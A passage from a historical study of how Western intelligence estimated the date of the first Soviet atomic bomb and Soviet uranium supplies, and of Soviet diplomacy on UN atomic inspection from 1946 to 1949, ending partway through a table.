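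| Date of estimate | Forecast of the first bomb | Uranium credited to the Soviet Union | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | No figure | Soviet science and industry, German help, American experience |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the earliest | 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves | Small pilot reactor at most, then American speed |
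| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953; almost certainly not before 1951 | Reserves that the CIA later judged too low | Probably shortages of equipment |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 | Larger reserves than in earlier estimates | American, British and Canadian experience; reports of slow progress |
| 23 July 1948 (British) | January 1951 | A limited supply | Shortage of uranium |
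| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; most probably mid-1953 | 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide accumulated | Heavy water and a possible plutonium plant |
| 24 August 1949 | Same as in July | Low-grade ore on an unknown scale | Same as in July |

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the CIA had been wrong by only "a few months". The error was about ten months if he meant the earliest possible date, but nearly four years if he meant the most probable one. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read the 1953 forecast aloud at the same hearing.

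### German scientists and their letters

Western intelligence had reason to think the Soviet programme was larger than the ore estimates implied. Some of the first evidence came from tracking German scientists. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer company had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues who knew how to make uranium metal. Others soon followed, including the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Gustav Hertz.

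Western intelligence opened the letters the scientists sent home. Most carried only a Moscow post-box number, but one that Riehl sent to his former secretary in October 1946 had an Elektrostal postmark. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* explains that the letters were far more productive than attempts to plant agents in East German institutes.

Soviet officials also flew some Germans to the Soviet Union for job interviews and then let them go home. Four of them crossed to the West in early 1947. One, the physicist Adolf Krebs, had met Riehl at Elektrostal and said that Riehl's group was making uranium metal on a production scale. He also said that a former director of the Jáchymov mines, Dr Patzschke, was prospecting for uranium near Tashkent. Afterwards Soviet security became much stricter, and officials stopped telling East Germans anything about their compatriots in the atomic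 programme.

One of Krebs's interviewers was a Professor Aleksandrov, whom Lowenhaupt identifies as the Soviet observer at the American bomb tests at Bikini in 1946 and a participant in the UN talks on atomic energy the next year. He was almost certainly Semyon Aleksandrov, the engineer who had inspected Jáchymov and Saxony for the NKVD. If so, one of the people discussing international control for the Soviet Union had seen its foreign uranium mines.

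The British had also learned in 1946 that a ten-ton freight car of ore was leaving the Jáchymov area for Elektrostal every ten days, or about 365 tons a year. This confirmed where the ore was going, but the analysts needed its grade to work out how much uranium it contained. A year's shipments would have contained less than 4 tons of uranium at a grade of 1% and about 18 tons at 5%.

Intelligence on the German scientists revealed almost nothing about how far the Soviet programme had got. British analysts did not trace one group to the area around Kyshtym in the Urals, near the production reactor, until 1951. They compared the weather described in the group's censored letters with Soviet weather charts, then worked out the route of a train journey that one of the Germans had described. An officer who had worked on supplies at Wismut knew many of the people in the programme, but he did not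 defect until 1950, which was also after the test.

Steury argues that the German scientists should have made analysts more alert, because Werner Heisenberg's team had been "on the verge of building a bomb" in 1945. This greatly overstates the Germans' progress. They had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Lowenhaupt says only that they were close to one. Riehl's experience with uranium metal was much more useful to the Soviets than a supposed German bomb.

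### Pure calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence of Soviet plans came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in East Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues knew that the Auer company had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal. By mid-January they had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month and that the plant would have to distil the calcium to make it pure enough.

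The analysts checked whether the calcium could have an ordinary use. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and about 20 tons of calcium alloys, mostly for railway bearings. American companies made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium metal a year for non-atomic customers. Steury gives this as total American production, but Lowenhaupt's figure leaves out calcium for atomic work. Either way, no normal industry needed 30 tons of distilled calcium a month.

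Frank Spedding, a specialist in uranium metallurgy at Ames, Iowa, explained that calcium gave good metal when it reacted with uranium fluoride. The reaction is:

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

One uranium atom weighs about 238 units and two calcium atoms weigh about 80, so 30 tons of calcium could in theory produce:

30 × 238/80 = about 89 tons of uranium

A factory needs extra calcium so that as much uranium as possible reacts. Lowenhaupt estimates the practical output at 60 tons of uranium a month, which allows for about 50 percent more calcium than the theoretical minimum. He describes the process as the reduction of oxide, but the calculation is the same because uranium dioxide also needs two calcium atoms per uranium atom.

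At that rate, the Soviets could produce 720 tons of metal a year, enough to load their production reactor nearly five times. In mid-1947 a source inside the plant supplied a document showing that three railway cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July. By the end of the year Spedding had analysed samples and found that the distilled calcium met American atomic standards.

In their June 1947 summary, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were apparently building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. They set the inference aside because they thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium for them. They also had reports that the programme was going badly. Lowenhaupt later blamed the analysts' "hubris", since they had not considered that the Soviets might be planning sensibly and that their own estimates of Soviet uranium might be too low.

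Steury finds it incredible that ORE paid so little attention to the calcium, and Burr writes that it failed to consider this information. Lowenhaupt's account does not support such strong criticism. The June summary discussed the calcium, and in 1948 and 1949 his colleagues used each new calcium analysis in the estimates as soon as it was ready. They took the evidence seriously but gave more weight to the ore figures.

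British and American intelligence tried to use the calcium for sabotage. In the spring of 1948 Commander Eric Welsh, who led British atomic intelligence, suggested having his agent at Bitterfeld add boron to spoil the uranium. An American colleague proposed boron that was nearly 90% boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons best. Natural boron is only about 20% boron-10, so the agent would need a smaller, less noticeable dose of the enriched material. The Americans supplied it, but the plant then stopped distilling calcium for a year. The agent refused to add the boron earlier in the process because he feared he would be caught. After the Soviet test, the boron was returned to the United States.

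Estimates based on calcium and those based on ore conflicted until the Soviet test. In mid-1949 analysts calculated that the Soviet calcium stockpile could produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From the ore supply, they estimated that 850 tons was probable and 1,320 tons possible. These ore-based estimates are lower than Arneson's figures for accumulated stocks, but would match them if the analysts assumed that about a quarter of the uranium was lost in refining. The analysts used the ore-based estimates and allowed for one 250-megawatt graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor.

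That decision was more sensible than it seemed after the test. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, so a forecast of two much larger ones would have been less accurate. In 1947 the Soviets also had far less than 720 tons of new uranium a year to process with the calcium, and they did not reach that scale until the Saxon mines expanded in 1949 and 1950. The calcium orders were therefore better evidence of the uranium supply Moscow expected than of its supply at the time.

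The purity specifications for the calcium gave a better clue to the date. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld specifications based on theoretical rates of neutron absorption, and in February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. Analysts guessed that Soviet physicists had been testing a small assembly that could not sustain a chain reaction. In fact, Kurchatov had started the F-1 reactor on Christmas Day 1946, and his team had learned what a working reactor needed. Lowenhaupt admits that the analysts' guesses were running six months late.

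### Why the forecasts were late

On 29 September 1949, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". Steury quotes him blaming estimates of domestic Soviet uranium that rested entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. Steury agrees that analysts trusted the prewar surveys too much, and suggests that, as scientists, they may have distrusted information from secret sources. But the calcium evidence included laboratory analyses and shipping documents, and was arguably more solid than guesses about unexplored Soviet rock.

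Machle was right that the analysts underestimated future Soviet supplies, but this does not explain the date well. In July 1949 they thought less than a fifth of Soviet uranium came from domestic mines, so doubling the domestic figure would have raised the total by less than 20%. They made a much larger error about future supplies from Saxony. When the CIA raised its estimate of reserves in 1948, it did not change its argument about the date.

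The June 1947 estimate included enough uranium to make a bomb. Its 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, more than the Soviets had gathered by the end of 1946. Lowenhaupt reports that analysts later assumed a yield of 200 to 400 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium. Even at the lower yield, 436 tons would produce about 87 kilograms of plutonium, more than four times the Soviet stock at the end of 1949.

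The analysts had said that the Soviet Union could not support two large reactors, a much more demanding test than making a first bomb. They assumed in 1949 that the reactors would need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year to run. The roughly 2,636 tons in hand and in reserves would therefore have lasted just under five years, not counting processing losses. That was a good reason to doubt a long programme on this scale, but it had little bearing on when the first bomb would be ready.

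Steury, citing the historian Charles Ziegler, also says that the analysts missed uranium deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946. Soviet production records do not support this, since the mines they list for 1946 were in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus. The museum's account of the Trust lists deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan and says that most of the first ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The production reactor and the enrichment plant were in the Urals, so someone may have confused the plants with mines. Steury also overstates the uranium content of Soviet ore, which he puts as low as 1 or 2%. Typical domestic ore contained less than 0.1%.

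Doubts about Soviet industry probably did more to push the forecast to 1953. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton 2014) describes how Groves consulted American executives in 1945. A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death", and doubted the Soviets would live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, the plutonium works DuPont had built. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought that without American knowledge the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium.

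Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, told American officials on 1 June 1945 that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, even with the basic plans. His lower figure was only a year too long, since the Soviet production reactor began operating in June 1948. Rafferty's estimate of ten years was for enrichment, which the Soviets did not need for their first bomb. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in less than a decade, even with complete American blueprints.

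Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed the Soviets would have to follow the American path. Steury likewise argues that American experience was not a valid timetable for the Soviet programme. As a guide to the earliest possible date, however, it was very accurate. Adding the American interval between first reactor and first test to F-1's actual start date, 25 December 1946, gives 8 August 1949. The Soviets tested their bomb exactly three weeks later.

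The close match is partly luck. The Soviets had stolen American designs and knew a bomb was possible, but they lost time to breakdowns at the production reactor. Still, the American timetable would have given an accurate forecast if the analysts had known when F-1 started. Lowenhaupt says their belief that a pilot reactor started in mid- to late 1947 was crucial to the minimum estimate. Adding the American interval to those dates puts the first bomb between early and mid-1950.

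The analysts then added another three years to get the most probable date. Lowenhaupt writes that the engineers who managed his section worked out the minimum time for a project and then allowed for likely delays, but he gives no calculation for the three years. Doubts about Soviet industry, shortages of equipment and the reports of slow progress in 1947 could all have contributed. The CIA's most probable date stayed at mid-1953 from July 1948 to September 1949, so its estimates don't fit Gordin's suggestion that many forecasters simply kept saying "five years" as time passed.

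The belief that the Soviets were short of equipment came partly from confidence in export controls. Steury says that comprehensive controls on uranium equipment began in April 1946 under CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to communist countries, but Western governments did not set up CoCom until late 1949. Lowenhaupt claims only that the Americans put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946 and so stopped a Soviet order in New York. He was probably using the later name for an American list.

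These early controls also left gaps. Lowenhaupt describes a Soviet purchasing group that worked in New York from December 1946. It bought about $3 million of goods, apparently for the atomic programme, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. In mid-1947 the Americans in Germany stopped shipments of vacuum pumps and special steel to the Soviet zone. Lowenhaupt could not say whether the controls slowed the Soviet programme, though he thought they forced Soviet and East European factories to make more of their own equipment.

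Analysts also left out Soviet espionage. In July 1950 the CIA still believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviet programme, although Burr estimates that it saved a year or two. Houghton (2013) writes in *The Principal Uncertainty* that the United States largely dismantled its successful wartime atomic intelligence organisation after Germany's defeat. American leaders thought they had years to rebuild it, and forecasts of a late Soviet bomb gave them no reason to hurry. Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues did have good evidence from Bitterfeld and Elektrostal, but misjudged what it meant for the date of the bomb, so Houghton goes too far in calling the estimates mainly wild speculation.

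### Whether Moscow planted the error

Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, suggested in his memoirs that Soviet deception had made the Americans overconfident about the uranium shortage. Steury rejects this and says the Americans' confidence came from prewar geological surveys.

The Soviets concealed their uranium. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, lists lead, tar, phosphorus and bismuth among the code names for natural uranium. Workers in the plutonium plant did not know how much they were producing, and the closed atomic cities did not appear on maps. This secrecy forced Western analysts to rely on old geological data, but the Soviets would have had to feed them false information to cause the error deliberately.

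The Soviets were well placed to try to convince Washington that a lack of uranium was holding them back. Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent at the British embassy in Washington, had access to Anglo-American atomic secrets and could have told Moscow what the West believed about its uranium. But Groves had already called Soviet resources "far inferior" in December 1945, based on a survey he had begun during the war. Soviet public statements would also have worked against such a deception. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret".

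## What diplomatic records show about the Soviet refusal

Stalin and Molotov settled their position on atomic inspection by cable in November 1946 without mentioning uranium. In public, Soviet delegates objected to the American monopoly, the loss of the veto, foreign ownership of mines and inspections that could be used for spying. In June 1947 they proposed letting inspectors visit mines and check stocks, which makes it hard to argue that Moscow could never have let anyone count its ore. But the offer depended on a ban on atomic weapons, which Washington would not accept until controls were working, so Moscow's sincerity was never tested.

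### The cables of late 1946

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* contains eleven documents from Stalin's personal files, with an introduction by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb. Ten date from 27 October to 19 December 1946, and the last is from November 1948. None is from June 1946, when Moscow first had to decide how to answer Baruch.

By October some people on the Soviet side were unhappy with that answer. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation at the UN commission, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October to complain of a "passive defense" that made the Soviet Union look opposed to any verification. On 28 October Stalin answered 31 questions from an American news agency and said that strict international control was necessary. Holloway thinks the timing was probably no coincidence. UPI (1946) reported the next day that Stalin had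 also said the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb.

Molotov was in New York for the General Assembly, while Stalin was in Sochi. In *Cable Nos. 97-98* (Molotov, 1946), Molotov asked Stalin to approve a four-point resolution on disarmament. The resolution made a ban on the military use of atomic energy the top priority and contained no inspection clause. Molotov added that he would speak about the veto, the bomb and disarmament along the lines they had discussed at Chernaya Rechka. Stalin had evidently settled at least part of the policy in conversation, so he may have had worries about uranium that nobody wrote down.

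On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin in *Cable No. 198* (Molotov, 1946) that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan because it lacked international control. He suggested adding a fifth point to set up permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies, and gave no other reason for the change.

Stalin agreed two days later. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (Stalin, 1946), he asked Molotov to separate atomic weapons from other arms. He wrote that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of other arms reductions should end once governments had made the cuts, because continuing it was "not to our advantage". He also suggested borrowing the American text on inspection so that the result could pass as a Russian-American proposal.

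Stalin was clearly considering how inspection might harm the Soviet Union. He worried that lasting inspection of conventional forces would do so, but expressed no similar worry about atomic inspection. He may have thought that atomic inspection would never happen.

On 25 November Molotov drafted a version with two control commissions, a temporary one for conventional arms and a permanent one for the atomic ban. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* (Molotov, 1946), he advised leaving out the wording that showed the conventional arms commission would be temporary, since critics might seize on it. Stalin replied "I agree" in *Incoming Cable No. 2151*.

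The two men discussed tactics frankly, but Molotov had good reason to keep uranium out of diplomatic cables, even if a shortage was dangerous. Soviet officials used code names for uranium even inside the atomic programme. Beria knew the uranium figures and had received Skobeltsyn's letter, but none of the cables is from him. Any reply he sent to Skobeltsyn would be a better place to look for concern about a shortage.

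In early December Stalin accepted an American draft as the basis for a General Assembly resolution on disarmament. The text Molotov cabled him, now in the Digital Archive, called for "practical and effective guarantees through inspections". A committee of all the members unanimously adopted a revised version on 14 December. The Soviet Union therefore voted for inspection in principle about two weeks before it abstained on Baruch's plan.

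Holloway argues that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly in the meantime, so it made sense for him to attack the American plan and offer a coherent alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection, but Gromyko had conducted the negotiations. If he was right, Stalin would have refused the plan with or without a uranium shortage.

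### The public objections

Molotov attacked the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in his speech to the General Assembly on 29 October 1946. According to a press report digitised by the National Library of New Zealand, he said that no country could count on keeping such a monopoly and that a scientific question could not be locked in a drawer. He also warned that atomic bombs on one side might meet atomic bombs "and perhaps something else" on the other. Stalin's statement that the Soviet Union had no such weapon appeared in the press the same day.

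Gromyko developed the point on 14 February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). The American plan delayed a ban on atomic weapons until negotiators had worked out a whole system of control, which he said would take time even if the work went smoothly. Meanwhile the United States was still making bombs, and he accused some people of wanting to use them for political pressure. He compared the ban he wanted with the agreements governments had already concluded against poison gas and germ warfare.

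The majority on the UN commission wanted effective safeguards in place before anyone destroyed a bomb. The Americans argued that control had to start with knowledge of raw materials, because an authority could not manage uranium it had not found or recognise an illegal mine without knowing the legal ones. Gromyko gave the fullest Soviet reply on 16 June 1948, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He asked, "Are raw materials more dangerous than, for example, the atomic bomb?" He complained that Baruch had offered a detailed programme for inspecting sources of raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. When the Soviet delegation asked for a date, the Americans said the question was untimely.

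Gromyko's complaint about the missing date was fair, since the American planners had deliberately left the later stages to negotiation. But his proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months of a convention taking effect, when nobody had yet tested whether inspectors could find a hidden mine or reactor.

The dispute over the veto mattered less for a uranium survey than the publicity suggested. On 30 December 1946 Gromyko told the UN commission that the plan undermined the Security Council by removing the veto over punishments. He also objected that it did not place control specifically within the Security Council system or make a ban the first step (Australian delegation to the United Nations, *Cablegram UN1072*, 1946). But in the same speech he called it "indisputable" that inspection bodies should take some decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946),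 in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, notes that Molotov had already accepted majority voting for day-to-day work. On these terms, Moscow could have vetoed sanctions after inspectors found a hidden stock of uranium, but not a routine visit to a mine.

Soviet delegates were much less flexible about ownership. In March 1947 Gromyko said unlimited control by an international body would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. According to another press report from the National Library of New Zealand, he expected the control body to have a majority that might make one-sided decisions. In June 1948 he told the UN Security Council that American industrialists and financiers would "lay their hands on the raw materials in other countries". He also said his government would not put any branch of the Soviet economy under foreign control.

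Countries without a secret bomb programme could also object to international ownership. In the UN debates of 1948, India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the majority's plan in substance but rejected international ownership of atomic raw materials while oil remained in private hands. She thought free inspection and control of production would be enough. A New Zealand account of the debates, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records her view.

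Inspection was the most sensitive issue, at least to American diplomats in Moscow. Papers published by the U.S. State Department (1946) show that in June 1946 Ambassador Walter Bedell Smith called it the basic question in atomic control, and that the head of the Eastern European division in Washington agreed. Smith suggested offering to discuss the control of all weapons. The embassy reasoned that a refusal or an evasive answer would expose Moscow's "pretensions". Both governments were thus making proposals partly to embarrass each other.

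A month later Gromyko told a private meeting of the UN commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he said no inspection could guarantee peace and only cooperation between nations could. By the autumn the Soviet leaders had decided that this position looked bad, and the delegation stopped dismissing inspection.

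Andrei Vyshinsky, a deputy foreign minister, made the plainest complaint about espionage in the 1948 debates. According to the National Library of New Zealand account, he said the plan would force Moscow to reveal the state of "its heavy industries, of its armaments industries" and would give UN inspectors, "and therefore" American commanders, "a complete map of military objectives within the Soviet Union".

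Vyshinsky's complaint went well beyond uranium. Geologists looking for ore as Lilienthal's board proposed would have had little reason to visit a tank factory. By 1948, though, the UN commission had drawn up procedures for air surveys and searches for hidden plants, and inspectors using them would have seen a good deal of Soviet industry. Hector McNeil, the British delegate, answered that international collaboration always meant giving up some sovereign rights. If governments balked at that, he said, "we might as well shut up shop". His answer on sovereignty was reasonable, but it did not address Vyshinsky's point about bombing targets.

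### The proposals of 11 June 1947

The Soviet position on mines changed considerably in 1947. Gromyko later told the UN Security Council that his delegation had first proposed controlling every plant producing nuclear fuel as soon as a convention took effect. At the beginning of 1947 the Soviet Union had only the small F-1 reactor in operation, with no production reactor or enrichment plant running, so almost the whole burden would have fallen on the United States. Other delegations wanted to include sources of raw materials at the same time, and the Soviet delegation agreed.

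Moscow then put forward a fuller scheme, a five-page document that the UN lists as *Proposals on atomic energy control* (1947). By Gromyko's account, an international commission would:

- make periodic inspections of mines and of plants producing atomic materials or energy
- check existing stocks of raw materials, atomic materials and unfinished products
- have access to any facility for mining, producing or storing these materials
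- request data and reports from governments and check them
- carry out special investigations when it had reason to suspect a violation

These powers covered quantities that a narrow geological survey could have missed. Inspectors could have asked a mine for its production figures, compared them with its workings and checked the uranium in store. Gromyko did not mention a general search for unknown deposits, so the scheme would have revealed less about reserves. It was also unclear whether the scheme would cover the Saxon mines, which had just passed into Soviet ownership, or the ore that Moscow was buying from Jáchymov.

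| | American plan, as the UN majority developed it | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Effective safeguards first, destruction of bombs later | A convention banning the bomb, with control of mines and plants starting together once it took effect |
| Raw materials | An international agency holds them in trust | Governments keep them and inspectors check mines and stocks |
| Plants making nuclear fuel | The agency manages them and decides who may build new ones | Governments run them and inspectors examine operations as far as control requires |
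| Punishment | No veto for a violator | Security Council decides, with the veto |

The American delegation objected mainly that the Soviet scheme left out international ownership, management and licensing. Gromyko claimed that nobody could object to the inspection measures themselves, but he did not address the American argument, first made by Lilienthal's board, that inspection would not work well on its own. In its covering letter to the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee had also preferred an agency with positive functions to one with "merely police-like powers".

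The Americans quickly opposed Gromyko's proposals. Two days after he presented them, Frederick Osborn, the deputy American representative, thought he could defeat the Soviet attempt to send them to Committee Two, which was working out the controls. Johnson (1947), a State Department official, recorded this in a note of a telephone call. Osborn (1947) wrote in December that the commission planned to reopen the discussion. By then Moscow had answered a set of British questions, but its replies arrived after the commission had finished its second report.

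In September 1948, no inspector had yet visited a Soviet mine. Vyshinsky then conceded a little more on the order of the ban and international control, saying the Soviet Union would agree to impose both simultaneously, according to another part of the New Zealand account in the National Library of New Zealand. He still rejected the majority's plan as an American-dominated trust.

In November 1949 a Soviet delegate answered the charge that Moscow had taken more than a year to submit specific proposals on inspection. According to the UN General Assembly record, he replied that the draft convention of June 1946 had already provided severe penalties for violations. It had, but enforcing those penalties would still have required inspectors who could find violations.

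The June 1947 proposals are the best evidence against the claim that Moscow could not allow a uranium count. Putting access to mines and stocks in writing would have been a risk for a government that feared a count above all else, but a small one. Ten members of the UN commission had already voted for the American plan, and Moscow could expect Washington to reject a ban that came before working controls. Moscow could also have withdrawn from talks on the details. The proposals show that Soviet leaders were willing to discuss a count, but not that they would have let inspectors into mines such as Taboshar.

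### Weakness, progress and targets

Moscow might have feared inspectors for at least three reasons: they could reveal that it had little uranium, that it was making progress towards a bomb, and where its important sites were. These fears would have changed differently over time. A government worried about looking weak would want to keep inspectors away until it had more uranium, while one worried about revealing its progress would become more anxious as the reactor neared completion. Concern about bombing targets would last as long as the United States had bombers and atomic bombs.

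The evidence that the Soviets refused out of fear of looking weak is entirely circumstantial. Soviet leaders knew about the shortage, and Washington could have used a low uranium figure to estimate how long its atomic monopoly might last. Stalin's public admission that he had no bomb does not rule out this fear, because he did not indicate when he would have one. But neither the cables on inspection nor the public objections link the refusal to a lack of ore, and Holloway does not mention uranium in his commentary.

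In the 1948 debates, Vyshinsky suggested using quotas to share raw materials and atomic fuel fairly between countries, and said this could break the deadlock. A country short of uranium might have welcomed such an arrangement. But the Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), an internal paper on mining quotas, told the delegation that it was a mistake to see quotas as constructive for the Soviet Union, and someone wrote "approved" on it.

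The drafters argued that quotas would do nothing about existing bombs. They also feared that quotas would give the "Anglo-Americans" an excuse to demand a control body, which would "certainly be turned into a tool" against the Soviet Union. They told the delegation to join only in exploratory talks, to find out what other governments wanted. They said nothing about whether the Soviet Union had enough ore. Their silence on this is weak evidence about 1946, because the Saxon mines had greatly improved the supply by November 1948.

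The argument that the Soviets refused because they feared revealing their progress is a little stronger, but it also rests on inference. After F-1 started in December 1946, an inspector in Moscow could have learned that Soviet physicists had achieved a chain reaction, which American analysts did not know. Stalin, as Gromyko remembered him, was determined to have a bomb, which gave him a reason to protect the programme. Soviet leaders were less guarded in public. Molotov hinted at Soviet atomic weapons in October 1946 and declared in November 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret. Time's *Atomic Age to Shake in Our Shoes* pointed out that even this declaration revealed little, because American scientists had been saying for two years that there was no basic secret to keep.

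Soviet diplomats may not have known about the facilities they were offering to open. When Gromyko told the Security Council on 16 June 1948 that control should cover mines and fuel plants together, the Soviet production reactor was three days from beginning operation. If he knew about the reactor, he was either confident that Washington would refuse or willing to accept a serious risk of exposure. If he did not, his speeches are weak evidence of what Beria's officials feared. The Soviet position hardly changed after the first test. The United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949), approved that October, covers talks in which Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet representative, again put forward the June 1947 proposals.

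Fear of revealing targets is the only one of the three that a Soviet official stated openly. Vyshinsky's "map of military objectives" was a debating point, but it reflected a real military concern. Inspectors allowed to visit atomic plants would have learned the locations of closed cities that Moscow kept off maps. The private directive of November 1948 also fits this concern. In a handwritten addition, someone linked the danger of a control body to the absence of a ban and to the "large quantity of atomic bombs" in Anglo-American hands.

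Any suggestion that Stalin and Molotov refused the plan in order to hide the labour camps is a guess, because they did not mention the camps in their cables on inspection. Prisoners helped build Combine No. 6 and worked in uranium mines and mills, so surveyors in Central Asia could hardly have avoided seeing the camps. A Soviet delegate would not have raised forced labour as an objection at the United Nations, so the absence of that objection is little evidence either way.

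## A reconstruction of what the survey would have told Washington

If inspectors had honestly counted Soviet uranium in January 1947, American analysts could have worked out that a Soviet bomb was possible as early as October 1948. A survey limited to deposits would have missed the about 220 tons of uranium that Soviet teams had brought home in 1945, and so would have given Americans little reason to doubt their belief in Soviet weakness.

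To reconstruct the survey for a given date, it makes sense to start with what Soviet officials knew, since even an honest government cannot declare a deposit its geologists have not found. We can then narrow that to what each of the three versions of the survey could have revealed, and compare the result with what Washington believed.

The table is based on the generous assumptions that officials were truthful and that inspectors were already in place. Figures from the records are in ordinary type, and inferences are in italics.

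| | January 1947 | Mid-1948 | Mid-1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet deposits only | 1,400 tons of reserves; Central Asian ore at 0.07% uranium | *More than 1,400 tons; ore still very poor* | *Larger reserves again; ore still very poor* |
| Deposits, declared output and stocks | 62 tons from abroad in 1946; about 46 tons in F-1; *11 to 20 tons recovered at home in 1946; about 250 tons outside F-1* | 66 tons from Combine No. 6 in 1947; 120 to 150 tons in the production reactor; *about 680 tons gathered since 1945* | *About 1,200 tons gathered since 1945* |
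| The same, with foreign mines open | 15.7 tons from Saxony in 1946; 1,200 tons of Saxon reserves (February 1947) | 150 tons from Saxony in 1947; *about 160 tons in the first half of 1948* | 321 tons from Saxony in 1948; *up to 384 tons in the first half of 1949* |
| What Washington believed | 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves; first bomb January 1950 at the earliest (June 1947) | Larger reserves than before; first bomb mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide gathered; same dates as in 1948 |
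| Earliest bomb, if inspectors saw all stocks | *October 1948* | *End of March 1949* | *At any time* |

The totals of 680 and 1,200 tons are rough and probably low. They start from the roughly 300 tons the Soviet Union had gathered by the end of 1946 and add the 1947 output of Combine No. 6 and the Saxon deliveries. They leave out Soviet output after 1947 and later supplies from Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, though ignoring refining losses offsets some of this.

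### January 1947: the deposits

A survey of deposits would have found 1,400 tons of Soviet reserves, well below the 2,200 tons that American analysts estimated that June. But the American figure probably included foreign deposits, since Steury quotes the analysts as estimating reserves "available to the Russians". Adding the 1,200 tons in Saxony brings the Soviet total to 2,600 tons, about 18 percent above the American estimate. The analysts' estimate of known reserves was fairly good, although they had never seen a Soviet mine.

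An American official could have converted the domestic reserves into bombs. Soviet plants recovered about 56% of the uranium in their ore, and a ton of reactor fuel yielded about 100 grams of plutonium at first:

1,400 × 0.56 = 784 tons of recovered uranium

784 × 0.1 = about 78 kg of plutonium

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the known Soviet deposits could have supplied about 13 bombs. Inspectors would also have reported that miners in Central Asia were digging ore with less than a kilogram of uranium per ton. Washington would have had good reason to think that General Groves was right to call Soviet resources far inferior. But these figures would not have shown when the first bomb could be ready.

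### January 1947: output and stocks

Declared output and stocks would have revealed more about the date, but an inspector could easily have misread the 1946 accounts. The total of 100.8 tons, including 62 from abroad, almost certainly excludes the oxide captured in 1945, and an inspector who had seen only those accounts would not have known about the omission.

Suppose he assumed that the accounts covered everything, captured oxide included. If he then replaced the uranium in Soviet ore with the 11 to 20 tons that plants had recovered from it, he would have found:

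62 + (11 to 20) = 73 to 82 tons

F-1 contained about 46 tons, which left 27 to 36 tons. The production reactor needed 150 tons, so the Soviet Union would have seemed 114 to 123 tons short. The captured oxide was a one-time gain, so the mines would have had to supply the rest. Saxony delivered 15.7 tons in 1946, and Ichikawa puts Czechoslovak deliveries that year at 14.5 tons. Soviet output brings the total to about 41 to 50 tons a year. At that rate, the reactor's load would have been complete between April and December 1949.

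Now suppose that the inspector had also seen the records of captured oxide, or the warehouses:

220 + 62 + (11 to 20) = 293 to 302 tons

After F-1 had taken its 46 tons, about 250 remained, or 100 tons more than the production reactor needed.

### From a reactor load to a bomb

To turn these tonnages into a date, an analyst would have had to allow time for making metal, running the reactor and building the bomb. *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers* (1946) records a British estimate that their plant would have to run for a year to make enough metal to start a pile, as early reactors were called. For the remaining steps, Americans could have used their own experience. They started the first reactor at Hanford on 26 September 1944 and tested a plutonium bomb 293 days later.

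| | Captured oxide assumed to be inside the 1946 total | Captured oxide counted separately |
|---|---|---|
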